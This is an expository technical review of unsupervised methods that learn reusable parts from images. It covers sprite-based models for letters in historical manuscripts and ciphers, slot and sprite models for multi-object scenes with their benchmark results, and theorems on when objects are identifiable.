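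CTC leaves some ambiguity. Because it merges neighbouring copies of a label, the model can paste the "m" sprite twice and still output a single "m". Researchers who later applied the method to medieval manuscripts found that it did this. Its "m" sprite looked like an "n", even though the transcription was correct.

### What an unsupervised result can claim

The results support a claim of unsupervised letter discovery for one clean printed book, but not for the cipher. Even for the book, the researchers supplied separate lines of text and set the number of sprites, and the model could change a sprite's size, position and colour but not its shape.

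The generator network, which drew each sprite from a short code, also mattered. When the researchers removed it and trained the sprites' pixels directly, the character error for training without transcriptions rose from 7.7% to 27.0% on the book and from 52.6% to 80.6% on the cipher. With transcriptions, the error hardly changed. The generator network is thus an inductive bias that helps mainly when the model is trained without text.

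The version with transcriptions starts with a list of characters and learns what they look like and where they are, so it does not discover the alphabet itself. It is still useful, since cutting out and averaging thousands of letters by hand would take a very long time.

Some earlier researchers had used "unsupervised" in yet another sense. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Durrett and Klein (2013), in *Unsupervised Transcription of Historical Documents*, described Ocular, a system that learned the font of an old printed document without a transcription of it. Ocular is a generative model of a printing press:

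P(E, T, R, X) = P(E) · P(T | E) · P(R) · P(X | E, T, R)

E is the text, T the widths and spacing of the letters, R the inking and vertical position of each letter, and X the pixels. The first factor is a language model, which assigns a probability to each character given the ones before it. The researchers trained it on about 36 million words from the *New York Times*. They also took the starting shape of every letter from modern computer fonts.

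The language model removes much of the ambiguity that affected the Learnable Typewriter. If Ocular read every "m" as two copies of "n", its output would contain many strings such as "tinne" for "time", which are very improbable in English. On 20 pages from the proceedings of the Old Bailey, a London criminal court, Ocular's character error was 12.6%, compared with 15.1% for a leading commercial program. Using a language model trained on other Old Bailey proceedings reduced Ocular's error to 9.7%.

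Learning the font made Ocular more accurate, but modeling how the press worked in detail helped more. When Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept the modern letter shapes fixed, the share of wrong words rose by 8 percentage points, from 28.1% to about 36%. Leaving out the vertical shifts raised it by 22 points, and leaving out the differences in inking raised it by 16.

None of this would help with a cipher in an unknown alphabet, where the characters have no known shapes and the order of the signs does not follow ordinary spelling. Later work on ciphers also uses outside knowledge. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Symbol Spotting in Historical Encrypted Manuscripts* (2026) searches unlabelled pages for signs from nine supplied alphabets, so it does not discover new signs. It correctly indicated that two collections used digit-based ciphers, which helps historians identify the kind of script.

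### Letter shapes in medieval manuscripts

Palaeographers, who study historical handwriting, often describe a type of script by drawing an ideal alphabet for it. The Learnable Typewriter produces something similar, because each sprite is roughly the average of all the copies of a character. Siglidis and colleagues trained a model on all the Fontenay charters with their transcriptions, then adjusted it to each charter separately. The resulting alphabets differed slightly between charters, such as in the tail of the "g".

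A sprite that averages different forms of a character can also hide the differences between them. One charter contains two forms of "d", and the sprite learned for that letter showed the upright strokes of both, each half transparent. Allowing two sprites per character separated the forms. The printed font Gotico-Antiqua has at least three forms of "E", and its learned letters resembled examples cut out by hand less than those of the other seven historical fonts tested.

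Vlachou-Efstathiou, Siglidis and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Approach for Morphological Script Type Analysis*, used these averages, which they call character prototypes, to compare two medieval scripts, Northern and Southern Textualis. Their data had seven documents in each script and 892 lines in total. They first trained one model on eight documents, then retrained only the prototypes for each script and each document. Because the rest of the model stayed fixed, the letters kept the same size and position, so subtracting one prototype from another showed where their shapes differed.

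The differences closely matched criteria that the palaeographer Albert Derolez had published. For example, the northern "a" tends to be closed and the southern one open, and northern letters have more angular curves. Derolez had also written that the northern script varies more, and the prototypes varied more between northern documents for every letter compared. But the researchers had made the northern and southern prototypes from documents that experts had already classified, so the match shows that the prototypes preserve the features experts look for, not that the model would have found the two scripts by itself.

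Some prototypes were misleading. The researchers left out "m" because of the double pasting, and the long and round forms of "s" merged into one shape. In northern documents, the "h" has an extended stroke whose position varies, so the stroke faded in the average. As a result, the "h" of one northern document came out closer to the southern prototype, despite having the northern stroke. Vlachou-Efstathiou and colleagues therefore advise checking the graphs against the documents.

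Finding something that scholars had missed is a better test of whether prototypes are useful. Vlachou-Efstathiou's *Reconciling Traditional and Computational Methods for the Analysis of Scribal Hands* examines 73 pages from 41 manuscripts linked to Henri de Trévou and Raoulet d'Orléans, two scribes who worked for Charles V of France. It uses principal component analysis to find the main ways each letter varies in the manuscripts they signed, then compares the unsigned ones with these. The letter "a" varies mainly from compact, rounded shapes to tall ones with an angular top, which is a factor of variation within a single part.

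On one page that scholars had assigned to Henri, the "a" fell outside his usual range. A closer look at the physical book confirmed what the letter shapes suggested. The page was Raoulet's, and the scholars had placed the change of scribe about three leaves too early. However, an unusual prototype isn't proof of a different scribe. Another outlier came from a manuscript that Raoulet had signed, and Vlachou-Efstathiou attributes it to a gradual change in his writing.

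The same two scribes are traditionally credited with Charles V's copy of the *Grandes Chroniques de France*, a history of the French kings. In *Interpretable Deep Learning for Palaeographic Variability Analysis*, Vlachou Efstathiou identified four distinct styles of writing in 68 of the manuscript's pages. Palaeographers can therefore get useful results from these prototypes, although the studies so far come from researchers who helped develop the method.

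Vlachou-Efstathiou, Baena and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Morphology for Historical Script Metrological Analysis*, returned to this manuscript with a new model to measure its letters. The older model could not measure them well because it scaled each sprite equally in height and width. The new model builds on a text recogniser from *General Detection-based Text Line Recognition* (2024) that predicts a box around each character. It stretches one prototype to fit each box, so it can't draw an "m" from two copies of an "n".

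Their comparison shows that accurate reading does not guarantee good parts, even with transcriptions. After full training, the older model had a character error of 1.2%, slightly better than the new model's 1.4%. But its prototypes had shrunk and picked up marks from neighbouring letters. The researchers had to stop training early, when the error was still 4.3%, to get usable prototypes.

They then measured letters and spaces on 160 pages containing about 280,000 characters. The proportions of the letters alone were enough to distinguish the four styles. The spaces between words shrank over the early pages of the first style and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the copying began lavishly and later became more economical with space.

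## Repeated objects in multi-object scenes

The sprites in the Learnable Typewriter come from models built for pictures of several objects. Unlike letters on a line, the objects in these pictures can appear anywhere, vary widely in size and colour, and hide one another. To learn objects as reusable parts, a program has to work out which pixels belong to the same object and which objects are of the same type. Slot models and sprite models both separate the objects in each image, but only sprite models store reusable parts, because they also keep a list of object types that all images share.

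Most tests use three artificial datasets. Each Tetrominoes image contains three non-overlapping coloured blocks from a set of 19 shapes. Multi-dSprites images contain two to five coloured squares, ellipses and hearts, which can overlap. CLEVR images show up to ten objects of six types: cubes, spheres and cylinders, each in rubber or metal. CLEVR6 is the subset of CLEVR images with at most six objects.

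### Slot models

*MONet* (Burgess, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) combines a variational autoencoder with an attention network. According to *Representation Matters* (2020), the attention network divides the pixels among several masks, and the same autoencoder then encodes and redraws each masked region. Together, the redrawn regions have to match the image. IODINE, also from 2019, starts with a guess for every object, then repeatedly redraws the scene, compares it with the real pixels and improves the guesses.

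Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, replaced this repeated redrawing with a faster procedure:

1. A network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors.
2. The model draws a random starting vector for each slot, always from the same distribution.
3. Each feature vector divides its attention among the slots, with more going to the slots it matches better.
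4. Each slot moves towards the average of the features, weighted by the attention it received.
5. After three rounds of steps 3 and 4, a decoder draws a picture and a mask for each slot and combines them into one image.

The slots compete because the shares of each feature vector add up to 1. If a feature vector matches two slots with scores of 2 and 0, the first slot gets 88% of its attention. If the first slot's score rises to 4, its share rises to 98%. This resembles explaining away, since a slot that accounts well for a region leaves little of it for the others.

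On CLEVR6, Slot Attention and IODINE both scored 98.8 and MONet scored 96.2. On Multi-dSprites, Slot Attention scored 91.3, IODINE 76.7 and MONet 90.4. These are adjusted Rand indices, as in the tests on body parts, but calculated only on pixels that belong to objects, so a model can score well without separating the objects from the background. *Unsupervised Layered Image Decomposition into Object Prototypes* (Monnier, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) cites an example published with IODINE's code that scores 100% on object pixels and 20% on all pixels.

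Slot Attention is designed without object types. Locatello and colleagues write that slots "do not specialize to one particular type or class of object", because they thought specialising could make the model worse at handling new scenes. Any slot can hold any object, and the model can use more slots after training than it did during training. Two cubes of the same type therefore have no shared entry, as with the object vectors of Jung and colleagues, although one decoder draws every object.

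### Sprites from video games

Early video games drew each frame by pasting sprites from a fixed set onto a background. In *MarioNette*, Smirnov, Gharbi and colleagues (2021) trained a model to recover the set from the frames. The model learns a dictionary of up to 150 sprites, each with a transparency mask. It lays a grid over the frame, chooses at most one sprite for each grid point in each of two layers, and can shift each sprite by up to half its width.

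The model learned recognisable characters, body parts and props from a few thousand frames each of *Super Mario Bros.*, *Space Invaders* and *Fighting Hero*. On an artificial game with known sprites, Smirnov and colleagues matched each learned sprite to the true sprite it overlapped most often. The average overlap was 0.65 when each true sprite was treated as a separate class. They could not calculate this score for SPACE, an earlier model that finds objects, because it has no shared dictionary of sprites to match.

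The size of the sprites affected what counted as an object. With sprites of 16 by 16 pixels instead of 32 by 32, the model reproduced *Super Mario Bros.* slightly more accurately but split more of the characters across several sprites. As with the letters in the cipher, reproducing the images more accurately did not lead to better parts.

A dictionary like this has uses beyond redrawing the frames. *Finite Automata Extraction* (2025) uses a modified MarioNette to turn gameplay video into grids of sprite numbers, then learns a short program for each sprite's behavior. This would be difficult with slots, because the program for an enemy has to apply to every enemy of that type.

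### Sprites that change size and colour

MarioNette can move its sprites but not resize or recolour them, so it would need a separate sprite for each colour of cube. DTI-Sprites, developed by Monnier and colleagues, can transform each sprite before pasting it. For CLEVR6, it stores six sprites and can change their colour, position, size and perspective. It fills one layer per object and can leave a layer empty.

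To choose the sprites for an image, the model starts with every layer empty. It then goes through the layers one at a time, tries every sprite in the current layer while keeping the other layers fixed, and keeps the sprite that gives the lowest error. Two or three passes are usually enough. On images with two objects, this search did about as well as trying every combination.

The masks can also encode brightness that belongs in the sprites' colors. On a black background, an opaque dark pixel and a half-transparent bright one look the same. Adding random noise to the masks during training discourages half-transparent values, because the noise affects values near 0 or 1 least. The sprites therefore developed clear outlines. On Tetrominoes, the noise raised the score for separating objects from 77.8% to 99.6%.

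### Four components and a layering formula

Baltacı, Loiseau and Aubry (2026), in *Deep Sprite-based Image Models*, compared the design choices behind these models and used the results to build a new one. They divide every sprite model into four components:

- The sprite generation module stores the sprites, either directly as pixels or as short codes that a small network turns into pictures.
- The transformation module predicts how to move, resize and recolour each sprite to fit the image.
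- The decision module gives each transformed sprite a probability of being used.
- The training criteria consist of the reconstruction error and any extra penalties.

The model then stacks the layers from back to front. If layer l has colours A_l and a mask α_l, which is 1 where the layer is opaque and 0 where it is transparent, the image is

C = Σ_l α_l · A_l · Π_{k>l} (1 − α_k)

The product on the right is the share of layer l that the layers in front of it leave visible. Suppose that, at one pixel, an opaque cube of brightness 0.6 is in front of an opaque background of brightness 0.2. The edge of a white ball, with brightness 1 and a mask value of 0.25, is in front of both. The background contributes nothing because the cube hides it. The cube contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and the ball contributes 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, so the pixel has brightness 0.70.

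### Comparing choices or blending sprites

DTI-Sprites chooses sprites by trying them. In the new model, a network predicts the probability of each sprite, so training has to improve both these predictions and the sprites. Baltacı and colleagues studied two losses for this.

One loss compares every possible choice of sprites. It builds the image for each choice, measures the squared error, and averages the errors using the probabilities of the choices:

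L₀₋₁ = Σ p(k₁) · … · p(k_L) · ‖I − C(S_k₁, …, S_k_L)‖²

Here I is the real image, k_l is the sprite chosen for layer l, and the sum runs over all combinations. For CLEVR, each of ten layers can contain one of six sprites or an empty sprite, so the model would have to build 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) composites for a single training image.

The other loss blends the sprites in each layer in proportion to their probabilities, and then stacks the blended layers:

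L_comp = ‖I − C(Σ_k p_k,₁ S_k,₁, …, Σ_k p_k,L S_k,L)‖²

Blending the sprites needs only one composite per image, but it allows several sprites to share an object. Suppose that a pixel has brightness 0.5 and the model has only a black sprite and a white one, each with probability 0.5. Either sprite alone gives a squared error of 0.25, so a loss that scores each sprite separately is also 0.25. The blend has brightness 0.5 and a loss of zero, although neither sprite is right. When sprites are scored separately, no mixture can do better than the best single sprite, and this pushes training toward making one sprite fit the whole object.

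The two losses are equal when every probability is 0 or 1, so Baltacı and colleagues kept the blending loss and used the Gumbel softmax to push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. The Gumbel softmax adds random noise to the network's scores before turning them into probabilities. They used it so that blending during training is closer to choosing one sprite.

They report that the time per training step grows linearly with the number of layers in their model and exponentially in DTI-Sprites. Exponential growth fits an exhaustive search better than the search that Monnier and colleagues describe. With ten layers, seven options per layer and three passes, that search builds 3 × 7 × 10 = 210 composites, which is still much more work than building one.

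### Results on CLEVR

The table gives the CLEVR results that Baltacı and colleagues collected, in percent. The object-separation score ignores the background, but the mask-overlap score includes it. Class-aware accuracy is the percentage of pixels with the right type, after matching each model's types to the true ones as well as possible.

| Model | Separating objects | Mask overlap | Class-aware accuracy |
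|---|---|---|---|
| MONet | 54.5 | 30.7 | – |
| IODINE | 93.8 | 45.1 | – |
| Slot Attention | 95.9 | 36.6 | – |
| AST-Seg-B3-CT | 98.3 | 90.3 | 20.8 |
| MarioNette | 56.8 | 72.1 | 16.1 |
| DTI-Sprites | 93.2 | 54.5 | 69.8 |
| New sprite model | 95.1 | 53.8 | 70.6 |

AST-Seg-B3-CT, a system from 2023, separated objects best. It gives each object a code but no type, so the researchers sorted the codes into six groups with K-means, a standard clustering method. The groups matched the true types with only 20.8% accuracy. The new sprite model separated objects slightly less well but reached 70.6% accuracy on types.

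This is a harsh test for AST-Seg-B3-CT, because nobody designed its codes for sorting. If the codes differ mainly in colour or size, K-means will group the objects by those properties. The codes may still contain the type, since a classifier trained with labels could usually identify an object's shape from the vectors of Jung and colleagues. But a program without labels cannot determine which differences between codes matter, whereas a sprite model treats colour and size as transformations, so its sprites have to represent the remaining differences.

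The two best sprite models nearly tied, but DTI-Sprites was so slow that Baltacı and colleagues trained it for only half as many steps as their own model. On CLEVR6, where they trained it for longer, DTI-Sprites scored 79.3% against their model's 74.7%. Their model's main advantage on CLEVR is therefore speed.

Even 70% is a modest result for six plain shapes on a simple background. Monnier and colleagues could tell all six CLEVR6 types apart by looking at the sprites. They attribute most of the errors to the transformations, which do not model three-dimensional shape, lighting or shiny surfaces, and so cannot turn a flat picture of a cube to show another side.

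### What made training work

Testing every design choice on scenes would have been slow, so Baltacı and colleagues did most of their analysis on eight datasets of single-object images, including handwritten digits, clothes, faces, house numbers and traffic signs. The model has to learn one sprite for each class, and its score is the percentage of images assigned to the right class under the best matching of sprites to classes.

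The model was more accurate when it learned its transformations in stages. Average accuracy was 63.5% when it learned them all from the start, and 71.1% when it first learned sprites with no transformations, then added colour changes, then shifts and rotations, and finally more flexible warps. On house numbers, staged training raised accuracy from 32.6% to 45.8%. A probable reason is that a flexible warp can bend a 1 into a 7, so a model that has warps from the beginning has little need for separate sprites.

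Penalties had an even larger effect. One applies to sprites the model rarely uses. Another discourages mixtures by being highest when a sprite's probability is one half and zero when that probability is 0 or 1. The table gives average accuracy over the eight sets.

| Loss | No penalty | Unused sprites penalized | Mixtures also penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing choices | 50.8% | 70.7% | – |
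| Blending | 47.0% | 50.3% | 64.6% |
| Blending with Gumbel softmax | 61.4% | 70.4% | 71.1% |

Much of the difficulty came from sprites that fell out of use early in training. If one sprite happens to fit many images at the start, training improves it further and the others never develop. This can happen even in DTI-Sprites, which tries every sprite. It scored 70.9% when it reset unused sprites and 64.7% when it did not.

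When all sprites had to share the same transformation for each image, the learned digits had similar colours and positions, which made them easier to compare by eye. However, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 67.1%.

Scenes with several objects need a different penalty, because two sprites in different layers can also share an object. Baltacı and colleagues penalized every non-empty layer. This raised accuracy on CLEVR from 59.3% to 70.6% but barely changed it on Multi-dSprites.

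### The heart and the 9

Multi-dSprites has only three shapes, but the new model did not learn the heart and instead built each one from two rotated ellipses. Two tilted ellipses that cross at the bottom look quite like a heart, so the reconstruction error is small. The penalty for using another layer was evidently too weak to prevent this.

The model builds a heart from two ellipses, which is wrong because the researchers made the images from whole hearts. The ellipse still meets several criteria for a part. The model reuses it, a person can name it on sight, and switching it on adds an ellipse to the picture. But removing one of the two ellipses leaves half a heart, which never occurs in the data. Moving a heart requires moving two sprites by the same amount, and nothing in the model connects them. A scene with five objects, one of them a heart, would also need six layers, but the model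 has only five.

It is obvious from looking at the sprites that the heart is missing. The usual score for separating objects does not directly show this, but the class-aware accuracy was only 65.9%, compared with 91.3% for DTI-Sprites.

The 91.3% accuracy overstates how well DTI-Sprites learned the shapes, because it often failed to learn the heart too. Monnier and colleagues describe a typical failure in which it learned a triangular sprite instead. A triangle can fit a heart about equally well in three rotations, and the model did not settle on one. When hearts appear in the sprite's frame at all three rotations, the sprite that fits them best overall is a rounded triangle. Since a triangle covers most of the same pixels as a heart, it can still earn a high accuracy once the scoring program matches it to hearts. So although class-aware scores are better evidence than separation scores,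 they do not replace looking at the sprites.

The failure on handwritten digits is harder to judge. Baltacı and colleagues found that, with the blending loss, the model drew a 9 by combining a circle and a loop from different sprites. They count this as an error because each digit was supposed to have its own sprite, but it is a fairly sensible description of a 9. The hierarchical networks discussed earlier share loops between digits on purpose, and many people would accept a circle as part of a 9.

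The same blending loss gave a less sensible result on photographs of faces, where the model mixed sprites to imitate lighting. A viewer would not call a shadow across a cheek a part of the face, but this loss rewards any mixture that lowers the error, even if the pieces are meaningless. The comparing loss produced whole digits, which suits this task, but it would not solve the problem with the heart, because it also allows two layers to share an object.

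### Settings chosen with labels

Baltacı and colleagues chose the penalty weights by trying several values and checking the results against the true labels. They acknowledge that this is not fully unsupervised, because someone with a new collection of images would have no labels to check against.

They describe their model as robust to small changes in these weights. Their own figures for MNIST digits in random colours show how much a larger change can matter:

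| Weight on unused sprites | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.2% | 86.4% | 95.9% | 82.7% |

With the best of these values, adding a weight of 0.001 on mixtures gave 96.0%, but a weight of 0.01 gave only 56.6%. Results on faces, house numbers and traffic signs were less sensitive. The best weight on non-empty layers also varied, from 0.0001 for Multi-dSprites to 0.01 for CLEVR. The published scores are therefore closer to the model's best than to what a user without labels should expect, and disentanglement methods have a similar problem.

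The researchers also gave the model the true number of object types and the largest number of objects in a scene. Monnier and colleagues had done the same for DTI-Sprites, and they chose its transformations to mimic how the artificial images were made. The number of sprites is probably the easiest of these settings to find without labels. On Tetrominoes, the error fell sharply until the model had 19 sprites, the true number, and extra sprites mostly became duplicates. A wrong penalty on non-empty layers does more harm. When it was too low, several layers covered the same object, and when it was too high, the model left some objects out.

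### Sprites in photographs

Sprite models have had some success with photographs that suit them. Monnier and colleagues trained DTI-Sprites with a single sprite on 327 side views of horses. The learned sprite is clearly a horse, and its mask correctly labelled 87.9% of pixels as horse or background. They also trained a model with 40 sprites on about 15,000 Instagram pictures tagged #santaphoto, and the sprites it learned included standing and seated Santas. The researchers show only the eight best of the 40. This is evidence that the method can find recognisable types in messy photographs, but not that it usually does.

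Images of house numbers and traffic signs mostly have one main subject. On these, DTI-Sprites reached 63.1% and 89.9%, respectively, when it modelled the background separately, while the newer model reached 52.4% and 80.9%. Predicting which sprites to use instead of trying them worsened results on real images, although the two models performed about equally well on CLEVR.

MarioNette can find repetition within one photograph. From a picture of the 2013 US presidential inauguration, it learned 39 sprites that reproduced much of the detail in the stairs, columns and crowd. Together the sprites contain about a tenth as many pixels as the photograph. From a video of a tennis match, the model learned pieces of the player, such as the head, limbs and shirt. In both cases the model could blend sprites, so these results do not show that each piece of the scene had its own sprite.

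### Slot models in 2025 and 2026

Slot models now handle much more varied photographs, with help from large pretrained vision networks. *FORLA* (2025) explains that slots trained only to reconstruct pixels struggle with complex real images. Recent systems therefore reconstruct the pretrained network's features instead of the image. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, note that existing slot models respond too much to low-level features such as colour. They add that these models cannot adjust the pretrained network during training, because the slots need a fixed target to reconstruct.

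*MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to having a shared list of object types. It adds a codebook of 512 prototype vectors to Slot Attention. The model first finds slots in the usual way and matches each to its nearest prototype. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps only one of them. It then repeats the attention step, starting from the prototypes that are left. During training, each prototype moves towards the average of the slots that match it.

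On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, prototype 268 picked out keyboards, prototype 240 umbrellas and prototype 208 trucks. Unlike ordinary slots, these prototypes are shared between images. However, the evidence for them consists of selected pictures, and Liu and colleagues do not report a class-aware score for the codebook. They did train a small classifier with labels to name the object in each slot, and it was 36% accurate, compared with 33% for an earlier slot model.

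The prototypes also handle repeated objects in an image poorly. Liu and colleagues merge matching slots to avoid splitting a train into several pieces. But two umbrellas in one photograph could also match the same prototype, and the model would then start its second round with one slot for both. Separating objects in photographs is difficult even without this problem. On COCO, the model scored 40.3 for separating objects, compared with 38.6 for ordinary Slot Attention, while the best models score above 95 on CLEVR.

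Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LinSlot*, look for shared properties instead of shared objects. They describe each slot as a sum of vectors for attributes such as colour and shape, with a shared set of prototypes for the values of each attribute. They first checked whether existing slots have this structure. They took two images that differed only in the colour of one object, red in one and blue in the other, and subtracted the object's slot in one image from its slot in the other. If slots are sums of attribute vectors, the same colour change in a different object should give nearly the same difference.

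On an easy version of CLEVR, two such differences had a cosine similarity of 0.66 for the same change and 0.22 for different changes (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Adding the difference between red and blue to the slot of another red object turned that object blue. On a more realistic set of rendered scenes, the similarities were only 0.22 and 0.10, respectively, which Gandhi and colleagues attribute to mistakes in separating the objects.

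Shared attributes are a form of disentanglement within each object. The model has separate entries for "red" and "cube" but none for a red cube, and no entry is a picture it could paste into a scene. The attributes also don't have to match the ones people use. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that meaningful concepts are often correlated, as "apple" and "red" are, and therefore adds a small amount of supervision to a slot model.

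## When images determine their parts

Correlated parts cause the same problem as correlated attributes. If "u" followed every "q" at the same distance, a model that stored "qu" as one part and a model that stored the two letters separately could both redraw every page exactly. The pixels would not determine which model was right, so any preference would have to come from an assumption about what parts are like.

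### The price of "qu"

A common assumption is that the best parts give the shortest description of the images. Suppose storing a letter takes 100 bits, one for each pixel of a 10 by 10 patch, and storing "qu" takes 200. Each placement takes 12 bits, enough to choose among 4,096 combinations of patch and position. If a page has five copies of "qu" and no other "u", using separate letters takes 200 + 10 × 12 = 320 bits. Using "qu" as a single part takes 200 + 5 × 12 = 260 bits, because it needs half as many placements.

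Other copies of "u" need a patch of their own, which changes the totals:

| Text | "q" and "u" | "qu", and "u" if needed |
|---|---|---|
| One page: 5 "qu", no other "u" | 320 | 260 |
| One page: 5 "qu", 60 other "u" | 1,040 | 1,080 |
| Ten pages: 50 "qu", 600 other "u" | 8,600 | 8,100 |
| The same ten pages, with a spelling rule | 8,020 | 8,100 |

On the ordinary page, the separate letters give the shorter description, because storing the shape of "u" a second time takes 100 bits and saves only five placements, or 60 bits. Over ten pages it saves 50 placements, and "qu" again gives the shorter description. The choice of parts therefore depends on the length of the text, even though the letters are the same.

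The last row uses a different code, which takes 20 bits to state the rule that "u" comes right after every "q" and no further bits to place those copies of "u". The separate letters now need 80 fewer bits than "qu", however long the text is. A hierarchical model can use a code like this if a larger feature lists "q" and "u" with their relative positions. On the page with no other "u", "qu" still needs fewer bits, 260 compared with 280.

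Choosing a code amounts to choosing a prior, since the ideal code length for an event is the negative logarithm of its probability. Minimizing description length therefore determines the parts only after one has decided how probable different parts and arrangements are.

Another approach treats two things as separate if one can vary without the other, even if this rarely happens. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) gives the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature, though a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. By this standard, the word "Iraq" is good evidence that "q" is separate from "u". The paper proves that factors of variation are identifiable if every combination of their values is possible and their effects on the image are locally at right angles to one another. Identifiable means that the data and the model's assumptions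 allow only one solution, up to trivial changes such as reordering.

### One slot per pixel

Other theorems concern slot models. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a smooth, invertible generator turns K slots of M numbers each into an image, and adds two conditions.

The generator must be compositional, which means each pixel in an image depends on at most one slot. The same pixel can depend on different slots in different images, since objects move.

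The generator must also be irreducible, which means that nobody can divide a slot's pixels into two independent groups. The test uses the rank of a group of pixels, which is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the slot can alter them. For every division into groups S₁ and S₂, it requires

rank(S₁ and S₂ together) < rank(S₁) + rank(S₂)

Suppose a slot holds the horizontal and vertical position of a ball. The left and right halves of the ball each have rank 2, and the whole ball also has rank 2 because the halves move together. This is less than the sum of the halves' ranks, which is 4, so the ball passes this test. If the slot instead held the positions of two balls that moved independently, each ball would have rank 2 and both together would have rank 4, so they would count as two objects.

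According to the theorem, if a model's encoder is smooth and invertible and its decoder is compositional, then each of its slots captures exactly one true object. The objects do not have to be independent. For example, a coffee cup and a table count as separate objects even though an image with a cup is more likely to contain a table.

The proof relies on the model's limited capacity. Suppose a scene contains two balls, each described by three numbers (two for position and one for size), and the model has two slots that hold three numbers each. If one slot drew the first ball and half of the second, and the other slot drew the remaining half, both slots would need the second ball's position and size. That would require nine numbers, but the model has only six. The slots could share the information instead, but then some pixels would depend on both slots, and the decoder would not be compositional.

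Under this criterion, whether "qu" is one object depends on how the letters move rather than how often they occur together. If only horizontal positions vary and the spacing is fixed, one number determines both letters' positions, so the pair is a single object. If the spacing varies, each letter has rank 1 and the pair has rank 2, so they are two objects even if "u" follows every "q". But letters on a line also share a baseline. If its height varies from page to page, each letter has rank 2 and the pair has rank 3, which is less than the sum of their ranks, 4. The pair then counts as one object again, and by the same reasoning so does the whole line.

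To test the theorem, Brady and colleagues trained 180 small networks on artificial data with two, three or five slots. The training penalised reconstruction error and a quantity called compositional contrast:

C = Σ_n Σ_{j<k} ‖∂f_n/∂z_j‖ · ‖∂f_n/∂z_k‖

Each term multiplies the sensitivity of pixel n to one slot by its sensitivity to another, so C is zero only if no pixel depends on two slots. The networks that kept both quantities low recovered the true slots, including when the slots were correlated.

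They then examined MONet, Slot Attention and a simpler autoencoder on pictures of two to four shapes. The same two quantities broadly predicted how well these models separated the objects. However, each slot had 16 numbers to describe five properties, and the slots also contained information about other objects, which the decoder presumably ignored. A model can therefore produce clean masks even when its slots contain information about more than one object.

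### Why a restricted decoder helps

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, proved a related result for decoders that draw one image per group of latent variables and add the images together:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K)

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem for disentanglement, because that theorem allows any decoder, including one that undoes whatever mixing the code contains. An additive decoder usually can't do this. Take two balls with heights z₁ and z₂, and apply the 45-degree turn that defeated independence earlier. In the turned variables, the brightness of a pixel is

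f₁((u₁ − u₂)/√2) + f₂((u₁ + u₂)/√2)

If this were a sum of one function of u₁ and one of u₂, its mixed second derivative would be zero. That derivative is actually ½[f₂″(z₂) − f₁″(z₁)], which is zero everywhere only if both second derivatives equal the same constant. As a ball passes over a pixel, the brightness rises and then falls, so the second derivative of brightness is not constant. An additive decoder therefore can't use the turned variables.

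If f₁ and f₂ were straight lines, both second derivatives would be zero and the turn would be allowed. Lachapelle and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the true decoder to be "sufficiently nonlinear". To guarantee that each learned group matches one true group throughout the data, they also need the set of training values to be connected and each group's image to determine its latent values.

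They compared additive decoders with ordinary ones on pictures of two balls. The score is 100 when the learned variables perfectly predict the true ones:

| Test | Additive | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Heights only | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Heights only, in combinations absent from training | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| Two coordinates per ball, independent | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Two coordinates per ball, correlated | 99.9 | 78.1 |

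Both kinds of decoder reconstructed the training images well, so reconstruction error would not have shown the difference between them. The tests with two coordinates favoured additivity because the researchers discarded every image in which one ball hid part of the other. They also chose how to group the latent variables, and whether a program could learn the grouping remained an open question. Smaller groups give a stronger guarantee but limit the images the decoder can represent.

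### New combinations

In the experiment with heights, the training images never showed both balls in the upper half. An additive decoder could still draw such a scene, because it draws each ball independently. Recognising the scene is harder, as Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) show in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*. They trained Slot Attention on pairs of shapes whose properties were closely tied, then tested it on other combinations. They scored it by how much of the variation in an object's properties the matching slot predicted.

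| Version of Slot Attention | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Additive decoder | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Additive decoder and consistency training | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| The same, with fixed starting values for the slots | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Most of the improvement comes from consistency training, which re-encodes mixed images and was later adapted by Jung and colleagues. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that if the decoder is additive, the conditions of the 2023 slot theorem hold, and consistency and reconstruction are both perfect, then the slots are correct for every new combination of familiar objects.

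The guarantee depends on reaching that optimum. When Jung and colleagues tried minimising the distance between the original and recovered codes directly, the codes of all images bunched together, so the distance became small even when the picture did not match the mixture. Their version therefore compares each code with those of other images.

Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, explain why encoders have more difficulty than decoders. An additive decoder must have zero mixed derivatives between slots, and this requirement is the same for all images. The corresponding requirement on an encoder depends on the shape of the set of possible images, including ones the encoder has never encountered, so nobody can build it into the encoder in advance.

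The tests used realistic computer-generated pictures of animals. Encoders trained from scratch with labels identified nearly everything in familiar combinations, but were right for fewer than 0.01% of images that paired an animal with a new background. An encoder trained without labels was right for 7.9% of these images. When only the pairing of two animals was new, accuracy was at least 95.9%, and the animals in those pictures never hid each other.

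Brady and colleagues improved the results for new backgrounds by using the decoder in two ways. They trained the encoder on images that the decoder had made from new mixtures, and they searched for the latent values that best reconstructed each test image. The search starts from the encoder's guess, so it can improve a poor one. Pretraining on very large image collections also helped, but it required much more data.

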